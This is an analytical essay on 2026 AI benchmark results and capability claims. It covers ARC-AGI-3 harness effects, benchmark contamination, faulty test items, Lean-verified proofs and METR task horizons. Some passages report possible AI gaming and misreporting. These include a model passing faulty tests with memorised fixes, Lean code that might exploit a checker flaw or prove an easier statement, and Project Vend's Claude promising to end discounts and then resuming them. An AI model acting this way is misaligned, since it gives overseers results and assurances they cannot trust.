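The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which Chollet began in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns, are probably the most careful attempt to use new tasks and a measured human baseline. In ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. One rule, such as "fill every closed outline with yellow," turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no specialist knowledge, only basic notions such as what counts as an object. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the series.

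The winning program in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search. LLMs that had only been pre-trained were still doing badly in March 2026. By late 2024, a contest entry that kept training on each task's examples had reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were also making progress. ARC Prize concluded that reasoning models have some "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

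ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its tasks use the same kind of grid as the older test but involve several interacting rules, and people need about 300 seconds per task. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored 41% on the older test at its low setting.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is told little more than that this is a game and the goal is to win, and has to discover what the buttons do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried a million random moves in each game to confirm that nobody could get past the introductory level by luck. Of the 135 games, 25 are public,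 55 are "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for a contest.

### Counting moves

A model's score depends on how many moves it makes. For each completed level, the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) sets it out, calculates

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's number of moves and $h$ is the median number among people who completed that level on their first try. An unfinished level scores zero. The second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

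The score depends on which levels a model completes and how many moves it uses, so it is not the percentage of games solved. A model that finishes all five levels of a game but uses twice as many moves as the human median scores 25%. A model that matches the median on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$.

ARC Prize has also changed the baseline $h$ from the second-best human player's result to the median player's, because one lucky playthrough could set the standard for everyone. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time. The effect should be larger for a model that finishes most levels. If the second-best person took 20 moves and the median person 30, a model that took 30 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

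Only moves count. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, a system can do any amount of computation between them without penalty.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

The best scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly in 2026. These all come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, where a harness is the software around a model that decides what it sees and remembers:

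| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Some of the early failure was due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so about forty frames would fill that space, and some levels take people around fifty moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, a method it calls compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,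 with about a sixth of the output tokens.

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden working between requests and uses compaction.

Press accounts differ on who made the Provider Adapter. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, described it as OpenAI's custom harness. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, ARC Prize may use either harness in its own tests, and its testing code is open source. OpenAI designed the memory features that the adapter uses.

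The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. If that setting turns reasoning off, the adapter should have hardly any hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation. ARC Prize doesn't say which difference was responsible.

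ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. OpenAI argues for the adapter on the grounds that its models are trained to use their earlier reasoning, which its products preserve. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would do worse too, and we wouldn't consider that a fair test of how well the person learns. So the adapter result seems better for comparing Astra with people, and the Standard result for comparing it with other models. An identical interface can still disadvantage a model whose training relied on features that the interface leaves out.

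Neither harness contains advice about the games, unlike hand-built harnesses, which ARC Prize had good reason to distrust. Researchers at Duke University built one such harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The researchers had supplied a strategy that the model lacked in the first game, and it didn't carry over to the second.

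The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes scores from the two harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage did the same. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large difference for two models released a few months apart.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, based on the official logs, that the average human tester scored 48%.

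About ten members of the public tried each game in a testing center in San Francisco. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games and kept only those that at least two people finished completely. The 100% therefore means that at least some people can solve each game, which the selection guaranteed, but not that a typical person can. All ten players finished one public game, but only two of fourteen finished another. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The 48% is an average of scores, so it includes credit for levels people finished before giving up and deductions for extra moves. Similarly, at least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but the average person scored 60%.

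The baseline $h$ also leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it is harder to match than the average participant's performance. Astra, in the adapter at maximum effort, still used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the baseline on average. Even its 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate for people, though that estimate comes from the public games and Astra's score from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize says in its paper that the private games are harder than the public ones, but in its testing policy it says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

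The people also had less reason to save moves. They received \$5 for each game they solved, with nothing extra for using fewer moves, and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes. Someone in a hurry might well press a button to see what it does, even if a few minutes' thought would have made the move unnecessary. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but it cost much more to run. Its run at 99.9% cost \$18,817, or about \$340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly \$13 per attempt before bonuses.

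### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on other difficult benchmarks have risen similarly. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest set, Tier 4, is at research level. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best model scored about 5% when Epoch released the set in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. Astra then solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models.

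The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers, and in June 2026 it issued a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The corrections can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty too, and the best early model had answered all of them correctly but received no credit, its true score would still have been below 50%. A model so weak on the sound problems is also very unlikely to have got all the faulty ones right. A bigger concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

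The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, with 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred fields. One question requires translating a Roman-era inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic dialect. The organizers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which partly explains why the first scores were below 10%. By November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools. Several generations of models have followed. The organizers wrote that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI, because the exam tests closed questions with known answers.

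### How a score can mislead

The simplest worry is that a model has already seen the test. ARC Prize found a hint of this when it checked Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention the benchmark or any colors, but Gemini's intermediate tokens referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the color code that ARC puzzles use. ARC data must have been well represented in its training. This doesn't show that Gemini had seen the hidden tasks, since it could have learned the code from public ARC puzzles, which had been online for six years.

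A developer can also train a model on many similar tasks without seeing the test. For puzzles with checkable answers, a model can generate new ones, solve them, keep the solutions that pass and train on those. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, using synthetic puzzles and a model of 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. o3 scored 3%, but the difference doesn't mean that the Nvidia team's model is eight times as intelligent.

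Faulty items are a separate problem, and they can make a model's score too low or too high. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers review the benchmark, removed the tasks they considered unfair or unclear, and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 the company audited 138 tasks from this set that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. When a task has a faulty test, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while one that writes a different, equally good fix fails. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The research organization FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicts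 about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, although the exam's organizers found a lower rate of disagreement among experts.

Defenders of the scores can reply that scores also rose on private and new tasks. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results come from private games that ARC Prize designed to be unlike the public ones. ARC Prize's test requests pass through the companies' servers, but the companies agree not to retain them. Memorized solutions are therefore a poor explanation for a score of 62.7%, let alone 99.9%.

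In ARC Prize's replays, Astra also appears to have worked out the rules during play rather than recalled them. It kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for adjusting two of a game's mechanisms in order. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

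Astra may still have practiced on games similar to the private ones. ARC Prize released a preview in July 2025, so every lab had more than a year to build similar games before Astra. ARC Prize's official leaderboard is meant for systems without special preparation, but outsiders can't inspect a company's training data to verify this. If practice explains much of the result, Astra should do noticeably worse on games with a different interface or kind of goal, which researchers could test.

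### Do the scores share a common factor?

If a benchmark measures general ability, models that do well on it should also do well on other benchmarks. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying factor, general intelligence or *g*, explains the pattern. In a typical set of human tests, one factor accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real capacity or only a summary of the correlations.

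*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to language models, using principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. For 19 models with results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, a single sum accounted for 90% of the variation. That is far more than in people, but partly because the models came out over more than two years and newer ones are better at nearly everything. Scores on reading, arithmetic and running tests would also rise together among children aged 4 to 14, simply because older children do better. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, a single sum still accounted for 77% of the variation.

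He also reports that the factor has weakened. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 it accounted for 92%, and among seven from the following six months for 77%. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, it fell to 64% once reasoning models arrived. That last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the second factor it suggests can't be confirmed statistically. Some of the decline may also have occurred because the best models were close to full marks on several of these tests by 2024. When all the scores are nearly the same, chance differences make up more of the remaining variation.

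Krakauer goes further and argues that models trade one ability against another beneath the common factor. His evidence is that the remaining correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative once he subtracts the factor, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. All five tests have nearly equal weight in the factor, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. What is left must then sum to roughly zero, and a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With $K$ tests that vary equally, the average correlation would be

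$$-\frac{1}{K-1} = -\frac{1}{4} = -0.25,$$

even if the models had no trade-offs at all. Krakauer's finding that competition mathematics and graduate-level science still go together after the subtraction is more informative than the negative average.

A common factor describes how models differ from each other, so it doesn't show how any of them compares with a person. Every model could be very bad at remembering what happened last week, and the factor would be just as strong, because no test in the set measures that. The factor could also come from shared training data. Krakauer cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it "artificial general achievement", meaning something closer to accumulated knowledge than to skill with new problems.

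His data end in December 2025, and more recent rankings sometimes disagree. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led an index that combines many benchmarks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That month, it tied for eighth with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, in a ranking based on users' blind votes, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Votes measure what people like, which isn't the same as ability. But if one score captured everything useful about a model, the two lists should have been more similar.

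### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote for OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize nevertheless says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike the benchmark's closed, deterministic games, a new job has no fixed goal that ends it, and the same action can have different results. ARC Prize says it had already made clear when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

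ARC Prize was less cautious about low scores. When models were scoring below 1%, it wrote of its human data, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." That asymmetry is reasonable, because a failure can be strong evidence against general ability if the harness didn't cause it, while a success is much weaker evidence of that ability. The same is true of fluent conversation. Astra's result removes the evidence that ARC Prize cited in the spring. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement in AI systems.

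## Mathematical proofs, long tasks and paid work

Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, whose designers know the solutions, an open mathematical problem has no known solution, so a model that solves one usually can't have memorized the answer. The exception is a problem that somebody solved in a paper few people noticed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing solutions. An overlooked paper can't explain the largest results of autumn 2026, because thousands of mathematicians would have noticed an earlier proof.

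### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}.$$

The sum is finite when the real part of the complex number $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other $s$ except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all those other points have real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these points, all with real part 1/2, but no list can rule out an exception beyond it.

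These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to $x$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt{x}$, which is 1,000 when $x$ is one million.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code that prove the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version of it. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), he worked with an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16. A hundred days before the announcement, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (2026) that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem.

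Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports who did what, according to Alpöge's note. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's technique came from calculus and fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps, but admits in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in them and that his description "might make zero sense".

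The evidence for this division of labor is mostly Alpöge's own account. His employer benefits when he praises Claude, but mathematicians also have a strong reason to claim good ideas for themselves. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" and thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore.

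According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the proof's main ideas is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These two properties conflict. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 1,024 must be at least 1,024, so a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof gets its bounds from a much more elaborate conflict of this kind.

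### What checking a proof in Lean establishes

Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, instead of writing an ordinary paper. Formalizing a proof in this way was extremely slow before AI systems could write such code. The mathematician Thomas Hales needed a computer-checked version of his proof about the densest way to stack spheres because twelve referees, after four years, had said they were only 99% certain of it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that formalizing it, in other software, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had taken 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that mathematicians already accepted. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin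 Buzzard, who leads the human effort to do the same, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

Lean has two main parts. A large one translates what a person or model has written into a very basic logical language, and a small one, the kernel, checks the translation step by step. The kernel could contain a bug, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

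Even a perfect kernel only confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone might write it in Lean as the statement that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a, b, c$ and all $n \geq 3$. This is well-formed, so Lean accepts it as a statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and no proof of it could pass. A different slip could produce a true and easy statement, which a model could prove without doing anything important.

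Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about any such code:

- Does its main statement say what the theorem says?
- Does it compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's announcement, gives satisfactory answers to all four. Human experts had already written and vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. Some of these checkers come with a proof, assuming standard set theory, that they can't accept a false theorem. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the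 theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

That makes the proof more certain than most published mathematics, but people still don't fully understand it. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. A week later Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument. As of December 1, nobody had substantiated an error, but the longer explanations, written largely with the help of AI systems, had not yet been fully reviewed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers \$1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

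Some critics object mainly to the lack of understanding. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. These are reasonable complaints about what mathematicians want from a proof, but they are weaker evidence about ability, because a system that finds a correct but unreadable proof has still found a proof. Checking the proof in Lean can't show whether Claude could have found it without Alpöge.

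### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

People agree less about who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. On September 8 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An unreleased internal model had produced the proof, which came with a Lean formalization. Hales already lists the result among formally proved theorems.

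Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent a year on the same problem, using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They had already released Lean-verified proofs for related problems. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a discussion thread anaguma began in 2024, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on or had access to the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. If it had, some of the human contribution came from people outside OpenAI. Buckmaster also accused Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, of urging him to remove Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the accusations "false and inflammatory". On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

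On October 6 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from its internal model, which have been checked to very different degrees. Buzzard counts 290 with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for instance, claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. Buzzard expected the remaining code to pass his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically.

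Stating a theorem correctly can also be hard. Buzzard points to a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what is in Mathlib. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check because it was short and already in Mathlib.

Marcus raised a different concern in August, when OpenAI described an earlier set of solved problems without listing the ones its model had failed to solve. In *Two critical updates re*, he calls this "a numerator without a denominator". The number of problems attempted matters for the 722 manuscripts too. If the model tried 1,000 problems, it produced a claimed result for 72% of them, but if it tried 100,000, it did so for 0.7%. A model with the lower rate would still be valuable to mathematicians, but someone who brought it one particular problem should expect it to fail.

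### Do the proofs only recombine known techniques?

In early 2026, when AI systems were solving some of the easier Erdős problems, a common objection was that their proofs only recombined known techniques. AI has since refuted an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, but some of the newer results still fit the objection. In October, the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complained that somebody had to reverse-engineer Claude's examples to discover that they exploited earlier work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026).

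OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros lie at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating as saying that the proof uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with". But he said he had never expected to see the hypothesis proved in his lifetime. The ideas were available to every expert in the field, but none had managed to combine them.

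The Riemann proof is a harder case for the objection. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different" ideas. According to Root.cz, it connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. Mathematicians have long studied all of these, so the proof could count as recombination and still provide the kind of new connection Tao described. If recombining old ideas can prove the Riemann hypothesis, we learn very little about what a model can't do by calling its work recombination.

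A narrower version of the objection is still plausible. Marcus, citing Tao, distinguishes solving open problems from building theory, which means finding the concepts and questions that organize a field. In August he saw no evidence that Astra could build theory, and a proof of an existing conjecture is only weak evidence of that ability. Alpöge also contributed the comparison with Stepanov's work and the substitute for calculus, so the new connection was not entirely Claude's work.

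### Does success in mathematics show general ability?

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people may come to see the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That wouldn't mean AI can do all easier work, because tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for machines. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 couldn't do anything else. Claude is much broader, since the same kind of model also writes software and answers questions about tax, but it could still be far better at mathematics than at most other work.

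This is unsurprising because mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning on checked answers. During the search for a proof, Lean can reject a bad step with very little computation, and the model can try again. Someone planning a wedding, by contrast, can't test different plans by holding it many times. A mathematical problem also comes with a complete statement, while much of what a new employee needs to know is known to colleagues but not written down.

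Software engineering shares some of these advantages, because programs can be run and tested. Parts of AI research might too, where an experiment returns a score. *Understanding AI* suggests that progress in mathematics could carry over to improving AI models, but that models could also end up solving the hardest problems while struggling to plan a wedding. To find out, researchers have to test models on other kinds of work.

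### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as the tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

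$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures human working time, and a model may finish the same task much faster.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #157*, reported in February 2026. After METR corrected its method in March, the figure was about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview it reported at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Taking 16 hours as exact, we can calculate $k$ from these two figures. They are 960 and 186 minutes, and 80% success requires $(186/960)^k = 0.25$, so $k$ is about 0.845. We can then extend the curve to higher success rates:

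| Success rate | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | METR's lower bound |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 71 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 95% | about 29 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | Extrapolated |

The last three rows are extrapolated, not measured, and assume that success on short tasks follows this exact curve. A model could easily do better than the curve there, or make occasional mistakes however short the task. The starting figure is uncertain too. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the fitted curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would drop to about 50 seconds. It would be strange to conclude that the model was worse at short tasks because it was better at long ones, so the four-minute figure deserves little weight.

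The large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is better supported, and it matters to anyone who wants to use these systems without supervision. In a 20-step job where one uncorrected error ruins the result, an 80% chance of success at each step, independent of the others, gives about a 1% chance of completing the whole job. A 99% chance at each step gives an 82% chance. A system that notices and fixes its own mistakes would do better, so checking matters here as it does in mathematics.

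Newer models are probably beyond what METR can measure with its current tasks. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and it described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

### Freelance projects, research and a shop

METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, which makes them easier to grade than a lot of paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about \$630. Human evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and it often delivered incomplete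 work or files that wouldn't open. The models of late 2025 could already win medals in mathematics contests, but they could rarely complete freelance projects acceptably without supervision. Those agents are now several generations old, so the 2.5% is weak evidence of how well Astra or Fable 5.2 would do.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction. Yet people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Because that figure leaves out failed tasks, the share of all tasks that succeeded without help must be even lower. If 80% of all the tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 40% succeeded without help.

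*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with less direction. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two machine-learning papers that were still unpublished, so they couldn't look up the findings. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out similarly. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. Still, the agents seem to have failed at deciding what would count as a convincing answer, which no program could check for them.

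Running a business depends even more on judgments of this kind. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat message. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and passed up an offer of \$100 for drinks that cost \$15. The shop started with \$1,000 and ended with less than \$800. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, but the shop's agent still nearly agreed to an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 American law. A year after the first shop, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #168* that another agent had made mistakes when it tried to run a cafeteria.

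None of these businesses used the models of December 2026, and the improvement between the two phases of Project Vend suggests that newer models would do better. Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived should want to repeat the experiment with them, because the Riemann proof can't show whether a model would keep a shop solvent. Failure at shopkeeping might not matter much under the *Nature* definition of Chen and colleagues, but OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, and very little of that work is proving theorems.

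The failures also give skeptics less support than they might hope, because losing money on metal cubes doesn't make a proof less correct, and a brilliant mathematician might also be a terrible shopkeeper. The model differs from the mathematician in how it responded when someone pointed out a mistake. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a discount when they were almost all of its customers. The model agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

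## Experiments with puzzles and altered problems

When a model running a shop loses money on metal cubes, it's hard to tell which part of the job it got wrong. Researchers who study how models get their answers therefore often use small, artificial problems and change one feature at a time. They can change surface details, such as names, without changing the method of solution. A model that uses the method should do about as well as before, while one that relies on familiar wording should do worse. Researchers can also make a problem bigger while keeping its rules. Someone who knows how to carry digits can add ten-digit numbers the same way they add three-digit ones, although a longer sum leaves more room for slips. Much of the argument about these experiments is about such slips.

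### New names, new numbers and irrelevant facts

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by a group at Apple, tested models on school word problems with superficial changes. The researchers turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated many versions of each. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and new numbers hurt them more than new names. Changing the characters' names shouldn't affect a solver that follows the right method, so familiarity with the original problems probably contributed to the original scores. But the strongest models' scores fell very little, and new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, which would lower anyone's score.

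Adding an irrelevant fact reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, the early version of o1, became less accurate. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model could easily have learned to use every number it was given. It could then solve most of the benchmark without understanding what the numbers mean.

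### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, instead varied the difficulty of puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They had reason to distrust exam scores. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggested that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data. With puzzles, the researchers could set the size of each problem and check every move with a simulator.

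| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forward | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
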